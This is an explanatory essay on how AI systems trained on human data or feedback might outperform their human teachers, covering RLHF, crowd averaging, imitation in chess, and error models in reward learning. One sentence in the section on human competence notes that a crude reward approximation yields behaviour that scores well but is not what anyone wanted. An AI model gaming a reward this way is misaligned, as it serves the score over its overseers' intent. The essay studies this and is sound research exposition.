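# Which assumptions about human competence let an AI exceed its human teachers

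## What does it mean for an AI to exceed the people it learns from?

Modern AI systems learn much of what they can do from text that people wrote and from people's judgements of the systems' own work. This data contains human mistakes as well as human knowledge. An engineer who wants a system to outdo these people therefore needs a reason to think training will keep the knowledge and drop the mistakes. The usual reasons are claims about human competence, for instance that people can recognise a good result even when they do the task badly, or that their errors are random enough to cancel out.

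According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), direct human evaluation becomes more expensive as models reason at greater length, and when the work nears the limit of expert ability, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors at all. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. For much other work no such check exists, and developers still depend on people or on models of how people judge.

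### How a model learns from people

A system's policy gives the probability that it will take each available action in a given situation. A reward function assigns each outcome a number. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The reward function gives one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. After many trials it settles on a sensible policy, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's request and the action is the whole reply, but nobody knows how to write the reward as a formula.

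People can supply the missing information in several forms. The simplest is a label, which is the right answer attached to an example, such as "cow" attached to a photograph. Training adjusts the model until its output matches the labels. Labels do not always require an annotator, because a trivial transformation of raw data can produce them (*The New Associationism*, 2026). The first and largest stage of training a language model works this way. Each example is a stretch of text and its label is the next word, so the model learns to continue text as its human writers would.

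A demonstration is a person's performance of the task, which the model learns to reproduce. A comparison is a judgement that one attempt is better than another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both to turn OpenAI's text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant, with 40 contractors as demonstrators and evaluators. The model first learned to imitate demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model). Evaluators then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, the assistant practised on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards replies that the reward model scored highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Evaluators preferred the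 result to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the model had learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

Lambert notes that a demonstration gives the model a specific response to learn, while a comparison shows it what a better response looks like. A model trained on comparisons can therefore learn to give better responses than any in the demonstrations, provided the evaluators can still recognize which responses are better.

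### What people may have to be good at

People who cannot do a task may still be able to train an AI to do it, if they can tell a better attempt from a worse one. Pure imitation would require them to do the task themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. An evaluator watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better of each pair. After 900 choices, made in less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. Demonstration is poorly suited to bodies so unlike a human one, and the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward function for a backflip. The test was a favourable one, however, because the researchers did the judging themselves and a backflip is easy to recognise.

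Someone who could never have produced a long piece of work may still be able to check one step of it, because checking a step is a narrower skill. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a legal-compliance assistant that reasons through 12 steps to a verdict. An expert can mark each step right or wrong, or mark only the verdict.

Some methods require people only to label the easy cases correctly, and rely on the model to generalize to cases that nobody can label. Others require people to state the goal precisely enough that a program can do all the checking. For a thermostat, this is the least demanding requirement. For a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, Christiano and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to build a reward function from the robot's sensor data. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone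 wanted.

So being able to do a task does not guarantee the other abilities, and it is not always required for them. Most people can scramble an egg but could not write a reward function for it. They can also judge a backflip without being able to perform one.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Whether an AI has exceeded "people" also depends on which people, and on how we combine their answers. Cunningham (2023) distinguishes four standards in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. All of them use squared error, which is the squared gap between an answer and the truth, averaged over the questions.

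Suppose three people each answer two questions, and the correct answer to both is 100.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 101 | 107 | 25 |
| Person B | 95 | 101 | 13 |
| Person C | 110 | 86 | 148 |
| The three answers averaged | 102 | 98 | 4 |
| The best answer to each question | 101 | 101 | 1 |

In the formulas below for the four standards, a is the correct answer, âᵢ is person i's answer, and E is the average over questions.

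| Cunningham's term | The AI's error must be no greater than | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person's error | meanᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 62 |
| Medium | the error of the averaged answer | E[(a − meanᵢ âᵢ)²] | 4 |
| Strong | the error of the best person | minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 13 |
| Super-strong | the error of the best person on each question | E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²] | 1 |

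An AI with an error of 10 would beat the best of the three people but lose to the average of their answers, so it would be superhuman only in the weak and strong senses. Despite the names, the strong standard is not always harder to meet than the medium one, and Cunningham notes that the two cannot be ranked in general. If person C's second answer were 114 instead of 86, which is just as wrong in the other direction, the weak, strong and super-strong figures would not change. But the error of the averaged answer would rise from 4 to about 29, and the best person would beat it.

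The super-strong standard differs from the strong one in comparing the AI with a panel of experts rather than a single expert. Cunningham imagines an image model that learns to spot tumours from several radiologists, each of whom labels scans from their own specialty. The model could outperform any single radiologist across all the scans without ever improving on the specialist for a given scan. Cunningham thinks imitation can clearly meet the first three standards, and considers whether it can meet the super-strong one the interesting question.

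All four standards require a truth that exists apart from human opinion, and sometimes there is none. A sentence, for example, means roughly what the average reader takes it to mean, so no system can understand it better than readers collectively do. In other cases the truth exists but nobody has recorded it. Many image recognition tests use human labels as the answer key, so an AI loses a point when it correctly sees a dog that the labeller missed.

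### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

The change to person C's answer made the average worse because C's error had offset the others and now added to them. Averaging removes independent errors, which vary from person to person or from one try to the next, but not systematic errors, which repeatedly go in the same direction.

Scientific American's *Hive Mind* describes a case in which people guessed at a number whose true value was 850. Their average was 871, closer than all but one of the individual guesses, because the guesses that were too high mostly cancelled out those that were too low. But when people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most say yes, because they know it as a large and historically important city. The capital is Harrisburg. A bigger crowd would not help, since the new people would have the same misleading knowledge.

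Let each person's error be b + eᵢ, where b is shared by everyone and eᵢ is random, with mean zero and variance σ², and independent of everyone else's. The average of n people's answers then has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. The same holds for repeated tries by one person. *Measuring the crowd within again* recounts an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. Averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart, which made the second more independent of the first.

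Removing a systematic error takes information that the answers alone do not contain. Confidence is a poor source of it, because people who are wrong are often as sure as people who are right. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes also asking each person what share of the others will give the same answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than the group predicted. For example, when people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who know it is Harrisburg tend to know that few others do. If 30 percent answer "no" and the group predicted 12 percent, the method chooses "no".

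The method depends on the assumption that people who know a rare truth also know that it is rare, and this assumption can fail. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, had students predict American football games. Across the whole sample, the method got 51.4 percent right, against 53.9 percent for a simple majority vote. Among the students who scored highest on a football quiz, the method was narrowly ahead, by 60.2 to 59.0 percent.

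### Why everything turns on the error model

In 2015, Paul Christiano made the general argument about an AI that watches a person, infers what they want and tries to bring it about. To do better than the person, the AI must at some point do something the person would not have done. A model that only predicts the person's behaviour never recommends this. As it becomes more accurate, it reproduces the person's behaviour more closely, mistakes included, so perfect accuracy leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Any improvement has to come from a separate assumption about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls this assumption, the error model, "the main affair" because it determines what the AI discards and, by implication, what it keeps.

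More data would not settle the matter. Christiano shows this with what he calls the easy goal inference problem, in which an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered even this problem unsolved. Suppose the table shows someone taking the long way home every evening. She may like the river, or she may never have noticed the shortcut. Both explanations predict the same walks, so predictive accuracy cannot distinguish between them. But an AI driving her home should go by the river if the first is true and take the shortcut if the second is.

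*HumanDec* (2026) provides evidence that predicting people's choices and being right are separate goals. It compared image models trained on human choices with image models trained on correct labels. The models trained on human choices were better at predicting new human choices in all 36 configurations, particularly which wrong category people would pick. The models trained on correct labels were clearly more accurate in 22 configurations, and those trained on human choices were clearly more accurate in two.

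Christiano concedes that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains. Driving from one place to another is a narrow domain, unlike designing a city or running a company. These models mostly treat people as rational with some randomness added, as in Boltzmann rationality, where people are exponentially more likely to choose better options. The backflip experiment went a little further and allowed a 10 percent chance that the evaluator had answered at random. That assumption is plausible for two-second clips of a jumping robot. It fails when a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because a crowd that mostly says yes, with some random slips, is indistinguishable from a crowd that is mostly right.

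Cunningham's formal model is mostly consistent with this, though the title of his essay seems to contradict it. If one person writes down everything she has observed, and a computer learns from that record starting with the same prior beliefs, it will answer every question as she would, including her errors. The computer does better than she does if her answers vary at random and it learns their average. Learning the average tacitly assumes a model of her errors, in which whatever varies is a mistake and whatever stays constant is true. The computer can also do better by pooling what several people know separately. Christiano's argument doesn't cover pooling, because it is about modelling a single person, but pooling helps only where somebody knew each piece.

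Designers can also avoid guessing which human actions were mistakes, and instead ask people only for judgements they are likely to get right, or give them help in judging. That moves the assumption about human competence somewhere else. The main candidates are these:

- People's mistakes differ enough to cancel when a model imitates many of them.
- People choose better options more often than worse ones, and their slips are random.
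- People err in patterns regular enough for an AI to learn.
- People can rank attempts at a task that they do badly themselves.
- A judge who hears two AI systems argue opposite answers will tend to side with the true one.
- People can reliably do the small pieces of a task that is too large for them.
- A strong model will pick up what its weaker teacher means and ignore the teacher's errors.
- People can state a goal so exactly that a machine can check whether an answer meets it.

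## Can an AI that only imitates people outperform them?

The hope that people's mistakes cancel out is easiest to examine in pure imitation, where the model only learns to predict what demonstrators did, and nobody ranks, checks or corrects anything. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when such a model can transcend its demonstrators, meaning that its average score exceeds that of the best single demonstrator, and tests the answer on chess. This definition is the same as Cunningham's strong standard.

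### Copying people and taking the most common answer

Suppose k demonstrators answer questions. Demonstrator i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x), and for each question in the training data chance decides whose answer appears. The data then follow the mixture

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x).

Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the answer that appears in the data. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit anything, the model ends up reproducing f̄ exactly. If it answers by drawing at random from this distribution, its expected score R is the average of the demonstrators' scores:

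R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so an AI that only imitates people never outperforms the best demonstrator. More data or a bigger network would not help, because the proof already assumes enough of both.

However, the way the model picks its answers can help. A setting called temperature controls this. At temperature 1, the model draws answers in proportion to their learned probabilities. At a lower temperature τ, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one, which favours the likelier answers. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the model always gives its most probable answer. This amounts to a vote among the demonstrators, in which the most common answer wins even without a majority.

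The table shows what happens when every question in a test divides people in the same way.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Score from copying | Score from the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| A shared misconception | 40% | 45% | 15% | 40% | 0% |

A temperature of 0.1 is enough to raise the score to about 90 percent when people's mistakes are scattered. If people share a misconception instead, lowering the temperature makes the model do worse than a plain copy, even though just as many people know the right answer as in the scattered case. The Philadelphia question from the previous section belongs in the bottom row.

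Different people must also be right on different questions for the model to beat the best demonstrator. If the same 40 percent were right every time, each of them would score 100 percent, and the vote could at best match their score.

Zhang and colleagues prove that voting works in two simple cases. The first is a single person who knows every answer but sometimes picks at random. If she does so on 60 percent of questions with four options, she is right 55 percent of the time and gives each wrong answer 15 percent of the time, so a model that always gives her most frequent answer is never wrong. The second is a group of specialists who are always right in their own fields and guess at random elsewhere. With five specialists and four options, the right answer gets 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/4) = 40 percent of the votes and each wrong answer gets 20 percent, so the vote is always right even though four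 of the five voters are guessing. But people who don't know an answer often don't guess at random, and if the four outsiders shared a mistaken belief, they would outvote the specialist.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic result on majority voting in 1785. An odd number n of voters choose between two options, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

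P = Σ C(n, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summed over every m greater than n/2,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose which m voters are right. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the group grows. At p = 0.6, three voters reach 65 percent and 101 voters reach about 98 percent. If p is below one half, P falls towards zero, and 101 voters at p = 0.4 are right only about 2 percent of the time. When there are more than two options, the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong one. The same arithmetic applies to panels of judges and to votes on the steps of a task.

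Taking p from people's average scores misapplies the theorem. Suppose 60 percent of the questions on a test are easy for everyone and the other 40 percent contain a trap that catches everyone. Each person scores 60 percent, and so does the majority, however many people vote. A model that learns from millions of writers has plenty of voters, so its performance depends on whether the right answer is the most common one on each question.

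### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues could measure this in chess because players have numerical ratings. They trained networks on human games from the website Lichess to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They didn't give the networks a board or the rules. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

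At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though one passage of the paper gives a rating closer to 1450 for the network capped at 1000. These two networks surpassed their demonstrators only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network capped at 1500 did not surpass its demonstrators.

The researchers also examined 100 games by the network capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than five points in some positions. They explain the gain by arguing that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and that because players blunder in different ways, a blunder is rarely the most common move. At the lower temperature, the network's move matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6 percent of the time,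 up from 22.6 percent, so most of its moves were still not the best available.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because random slips largely explain why players rated 1000 are weaker than those rated 1500, but not why players rated 1500 are weaker than those rated 2000. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, they found that moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. This fits the idea that voting needs diverse data, but the evidence is weak because there were only three datasets and the common positions came mainly from openings and endgames. Varied moves are also not the same as independent errors, since stronger players may vary less because more of them know the same good openings.

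The vote is only partly literal, because almost every position after about move 15 is new and no crowd of players has faced it. The network must treat it like similar positions, and the proofs do not cover that step. Lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but that test compared each model with itself at other temperatures, not with the people who wrote its training text. The researchers add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

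### Specialists, and knowledge that nobody has in full

A vote gives every demonstrator equal weight on every question. Real writers choose their subjects, which gives imitation another way to succeed. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection and distinguishes it from skill denoising, which voting achieves.

If a lawyer is right on 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of plumbing questions, and a plumber has the reverse record, each scores 60 percent on a test with equal numbers of both. If each writes 80 percent of the answers in their own field, a model that copies the mixture is right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent of the time, which beats both of them without any change of temperature. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which assumed that every demonstrator was equally likely to answer every question. The model would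 score 60 percent if the two wrote equally about everything, and 42 percent if each wrote only 20 percent of the answers in their own field.

Abreu and colleagues turn this into a condition. For two demonstrators a and b, let r be each one's expected score on a question and g the probability that an answer to it comes from that person. To beat both by copying, the model needs

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0.

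For an AI that only imitates people to outperform them, the people who write about a question should tend to be the ones who are better at answering it. Cunningham thinks language models work as well as they do because this is usually true, but he expects bad answers on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write the most may be the least accurate. In 2023, GPT-4 answered a question about the characteristics of Virgos as an astrologer would.

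To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues built a network of facts about fictional people, places and things, so that the facts could not have appeared in the language model's earlier training data. Simulated demonstrators each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. When 100 of them each knew a random 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the demonstrators'. In the test of skill selection, each demonstrator knew as little as 1 percent of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough demonstrators and they wrote mostly about what they knew, but it fell as they wrote more about what they didn't know.

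The remaining category, skill generalization, covers questions that no demonstrator can answer. Suppose one person writes that Maria works for a certain company and another writes that the company has its head office in Lyon. Neither knows which city Maria's employer is based in, but a model trained on what both wrote might work it out. This proved much harder. After training on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single demonstrator could answer, the model got 34 percent right when the two facts came from different people. Relying on which words appear together would have scored 20 percent. More varied phrasing raised the model's score to 37 percent.

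When the model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering, its accuracy passed 60 percent. Naming the company splits a question that nobody can answer into two questions that each have someone who can answer them. The experiments confirm that each route can work when the data meet its condition, but the simulated people were designed to have the required habits, so the results don't show how far real writers share them.

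Cunningham had described similar routes in 2023 as noise, specialization and interpolation, and added two more.

| Cunningham's mechanism | Abreu and colleagues' term | What people must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Skill denoising | They give the right answer more often than any single wrong one. |
| Specialization | Skill selection | They write mostly about what they know. |
| Interpolation | Skill generalization | Between them, they get all the pieces right. |
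| Priors | None | They record accurately what they see, even if they cannot explain it. |
| Tacit knowledge | None | They judge a case correctly when they meet it, even if they cannot say why. |

Interpolation also depends on how the effects of different features combine in the world. Suppose one letting agent has seen that a house with a garden and a garage rents for 800, and that the same house without the garden rents for 600. Another agent has also seen the 800 house, and has seen that it would rent for 700 without the garage. A model that learns from both agents can infer that the house would rent for 500 with neither, although neither agent has enough information to do so. Cunningham's formal example has this structure. The answer is right only if the effects of the garden and the garage are additive, which the agents' competence cannot guarantee.

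A model that uses people's tacit knowledge does more than imitate them, because it learns from their judgements rather than their own attempts at the task, as in the backflip experiment.

### Predicting what people write down

Cunningham uses "priors" to mean the patterns a learner expects before it sees the data. A computer with better priors than ours could find a regularity in human records that no human had noticed. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the argument using the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws of their motion. An AI trained on text from before 1602 to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would do better if it could calculate where Mars would be. Training would therefore strengthen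 whatever parts of the network help with that calculation, whether or not Brahe could have done it himself.

This argument requires little human competence. Brahe has to look carefully and write down what he sees, but he doesn't have to understand it. However, if his instrument always pointed slightly too far east, the AI would learn to reproduce that error in its predictions of the planet's position.

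Predicting Brahe's entries can take knowledge that he lacked, because they depend on Mars as well as on him. This offers a way around Christiano's point that a perfect predictor of a person only mimics that person. But the model may use that knowledge only with some prompts. Cunningham expects a model asked where Venus will be on 16 June to answer as a person would. He expects it to give its own best prediction if it is asked instead to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

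Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested something close to the Brahe argument. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planet positions. It predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that had learned Newton's laws should have picked this up easily, since force follows from the masses and distances. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described the predictions, they got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of the formulas, force did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the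 true masses, positions and velocities.

Networks trained on lists of Othello moves similarly learned enough of the board to predict the next move. They often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

So excellent prediction does not require the deeper law. This does not refute the whole argument, because predicting orbits that well is already more than Brahe could do. But it is evidence against expecting the predictions to come with a law that people could reuse elsewhere.

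*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 symbols, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from growing. When their network received the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's account of orbits, but when it received only the last two, it encoded Newton's forces almost exactly.

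But the networks that fitted ellipses made better predictions, so training that rewards only prediction would have favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's equations. The researchers who imposed the restriction to two positions already knew that Newton's equations need no more.

### Can a model trained on old books discover what came later?

Planetary positions are much simpler than human writing. Some researchers now train language models on text from before a chosen date and test whether they can make discoveries that people made later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They showed it a few Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new programming problem. All its correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that encoded a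 message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. The model had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany because some later text had been included by mistake. Success on such a test may therefore come from leaked text, which makes a failure easier to trust.

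Failures are common so far. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it the experiments that led to modern physics. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly produced plausible-sounding text in the style of the period without a working explanation.

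Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are structurally unable to propose premises like those of general relativity. Einstein had very little data that pointed to the theory, so a system that learns general rules from many examples would have had almost nothing to learn from. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences if it were given Einstein's premises.

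The evidence does not yet establish a firm limit on what an AI can learn by imitation. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer that scored up to 100 percent on a task where blending the training examples provably scores zero. This removes one reason to think such networks can only recombine what they have seen, but it doesn't show whether language models trained on human text do more. The models trained on old books are also small, and their training text is full of scanning errors.

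Evidence from today's strongest systems doesn't settle the question either. In May 2026, 张 reports, an AI overturned an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist and computer scientist who worked on the orbit experiment, called this a real conceptual advance, though one that drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. But developers now train their leading models with reinforcement learning as well as on human text, so a success like this cannot be credited to imitation alone.

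## Are human mistakes random enough to reveal what people want?

An AI that copies people's most common action needs examples of people acting in similar situations. In reward learning, the AI instead looks for a reward function that would explain what people did. It then searches for the best way to earn that reward, which may be something nobody has tried. Reward learning usually models human error with Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people depart from the best action only through random slips.

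### The Boltzmann model

The model starts from the long-run value of an action, written Q(s, a) for action a in situation s. This is the immediate reward plus the rewards a person can expect later if she goes on to act as well as possible. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its full amount. The probability that she takes action a is then

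P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to her.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the human picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and her behaviour reveals nothing about what she wants. As β grows towards infinity, her chance of choosing the best action approaches 100 percent. If two actions differ in value by 1, she picks the better one 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and 95 percent of the time at β = 3.

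Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the exponential form by considering a person who settles for a good enough result. Suppose an observer knows only that her choices fall short of the best possible reward by an average of ε. Many patterns of choice would fit. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the observer picks the most spread-out of these, the one that maximises −Σ p log p, because picking any other would assume information the observer doesn't have. In that pattern, the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(β × reward), and a larger ε gives a smaller β.

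This makes the formula a sensible guess for an observer who knows nothing else about how someone errs, but it isn't evidence that people err this way. If the observer knows something besides ε, such as that the person is impatient, the argument no longer leads to the same formula.

The AI learns from choices by applying Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function. After each observed choice, it raises the probability of the candidates under which that choice was likely. Jeon and colleagues show that the same rule covers many kinds of behaviour. For instance, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that she preferred stopping it to whatever it was about to do. The AI also has to know what the options were. It treats a demonstration as a choice among everything the person could have done, including things that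 may never have occurred to her.

### How random slips let an AI do better

With two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B))),

which rearranges to

Q_A − Q_B = (1/β) × ln(P(A) / P(B)).

Suppose β = 1 and a person picks A 73 percent of the time. The value gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. She therefore loses 1 on 27 percent of her choices, an average of 0.27 per choice. An agent that always picks A loses nothing, so it does better than the person it learned from.

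Taking her most common choice would have given the same result here, but knowing the size of the gap is useful when the options change. If she also picks B over C 73 percent of the time, then A is worth 2 more than C, and the AI can predict that she would pick A over C 88 percent of the time without seeing her make that choice. If the value of a route home depends on its length and views, the AI can estimate how much she cares about each and recommend a road she has never taken.

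From her choices, the AI can infer only the product of β and the gap, so the gap would be 0.5 if β were 2. But the AI doesn't need to know β to find the better option, because A has the higher value for any positive β.

### When people misjudge the options

Suppose a student chooses each evening between studying and watching television. Studying is worth 4 to her, but the benefit arrives next week. Television is worth 2 immediately. On reflection she would count next week's benefit in full, but in the evening she gives it only a quarter of its weight. Studying then feels worth 1 and television 2, so with β = 1 she watches television 73 percent of the time.

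An AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality with the patient discount factor sees the student choose television 73 percent of the time, as before. It concludes that television is worth 1 more to her than studying, when it is worth 2 less. An agent that acts on this conclusion always chooses television and earns 2 an evening, while the student earns an average of 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 4 = 2.54 because she sometimes studies. The AI treats her studying as random error, although it was the better choice. Watching her for more evenings would only make the AI more certain of the wrong answer.

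The formula excludes this kind of mistake because it uses the true Q, which assumes that people know the value of every option and err only in choosing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) likewise points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to estimate the value of its actions perfectly. That includes knowing what each action will lead to, how likely each outcome is and how much the outcomes matter. A Boltzmann-rational chess player rated 1000 would know the exact value of every legal move and would lose only because she sometimes chose a worse one at random.

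Real beginners lose because they don't see the opponent's reply. Their blunders may still differ enough for a vote to remove them, as in the chess experiment. But reward learning also relies on how often people make each mistake, and when a player blunders because she missed the reply, we learn little about how much she minds losing a queen.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving simulation in which a car earns 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, the car has a 40 percent chance of slipping sideways. A driver who sees everything steers around the ice, but one with a strong tendency to overlook ice drives straight across it, close to the parked cars. She is choosing the best route given what she perceives. An observer who assumes that she noticed the ice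 would have to conclude that she minds a crash less than she does. The researchers found that standard reward learning from demonstrations was not guaranteed to recover the behaviour of these simulated inattentive drivers.

### What biased behaviour does to the inference

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much harm the wrong model of human error does. They simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the AI's answer, and because real people have several biases at once.

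A perfectly rational planner solves the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation s by the situations s′ that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

In words, for each action she adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of what comes next, weights each outcome by its probability P, and takes the highest total. Chan and colleagues modeled biased people by altering one part of this equation at a time.

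| Part of the equation | Alteration | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | A weighted average that favours better actions | Random slips (Boltzmann) |
| The probabilities P | Likely outcomes become more likely still | Illusion of control |
| The probabilities P | Good outcomes become more likely, or less | Optimism or pessimism |
| The reward r | Large amounts shrink, and losses can weigh more than gains | Loss aversion |
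| The sum of present and future reward | A maximum instead of a sum | Attention only to the most intense moment |
| The discount factor γ or the number of steps planned | A lower γ or a shorter plan | Short-sightedness |

The researchers placed these simulated people in 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. They also used an icy grid with holes and a simulation of a car merging into traffic. In each case, they scored the AI by the final probability it gave the true reward function.

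When the AI treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its inference could be worse than its prior, so it would have done better to ignore her behaviour. This can happen because the AI becomes confident in a wrong answer, as it did with the student. In one example, a short-sighted person on the grid walked to a nearby reward because she couldn't see as far as the other one, and the AI inferred that the other reward could not be much larger.

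The error model didn't have to be perfect. In many cases, an AI that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of an AI that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about her wishes than a perfectly rational one, provided the AI has the right model of her bias. In the merging task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much she cared about speed. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead did the same when speed mattered little to her, but went off the road to overtake when it mattered a lot. With four candidate reward functions, a blind guess gives the true one a probability of 25 percent. On average, the AI still gave it about 25 percent after watching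 the driver who planned seven steps ahead, but about 50 percent after watching one who planned three.

Random slips can be informative for a similar reason. Someone who never errs picks A over B every time, whether A is slightly or vastly better. A Boltzmann-rational person picks A more often as the gap widens, so the frequency of her slips shows how strongly she prefers A. The researchers prove that in some cases perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

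The result weakens the idea that an AI needs competent demonstrators, but someone must instead supply an accurate model of the demonstrators' errors. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that doing better with a biased person than with a rational one requires a precise model of the bias. Each of their simulated people had only one bias, which the researchers had chosen.

### Real people in a cooking game

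Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested the Boltzmann model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The goal of the game is known, so the researchers could check whether the model predicts people's actions when given the right reward function. In all three kitchens they tested, it predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing.

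The researchers blame the assumption that mistakes are independent. Suppose someone has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although B is shorter. If she wants the shortest route, the Boltzmann model treats the four days as unrelated mistakes and assigns a high probability to B on the fifth day. Most people would predict A, because habits persist. The researchers give examples from each kitchen in which a player returned to the same situation several times and repeated the same inferior action.

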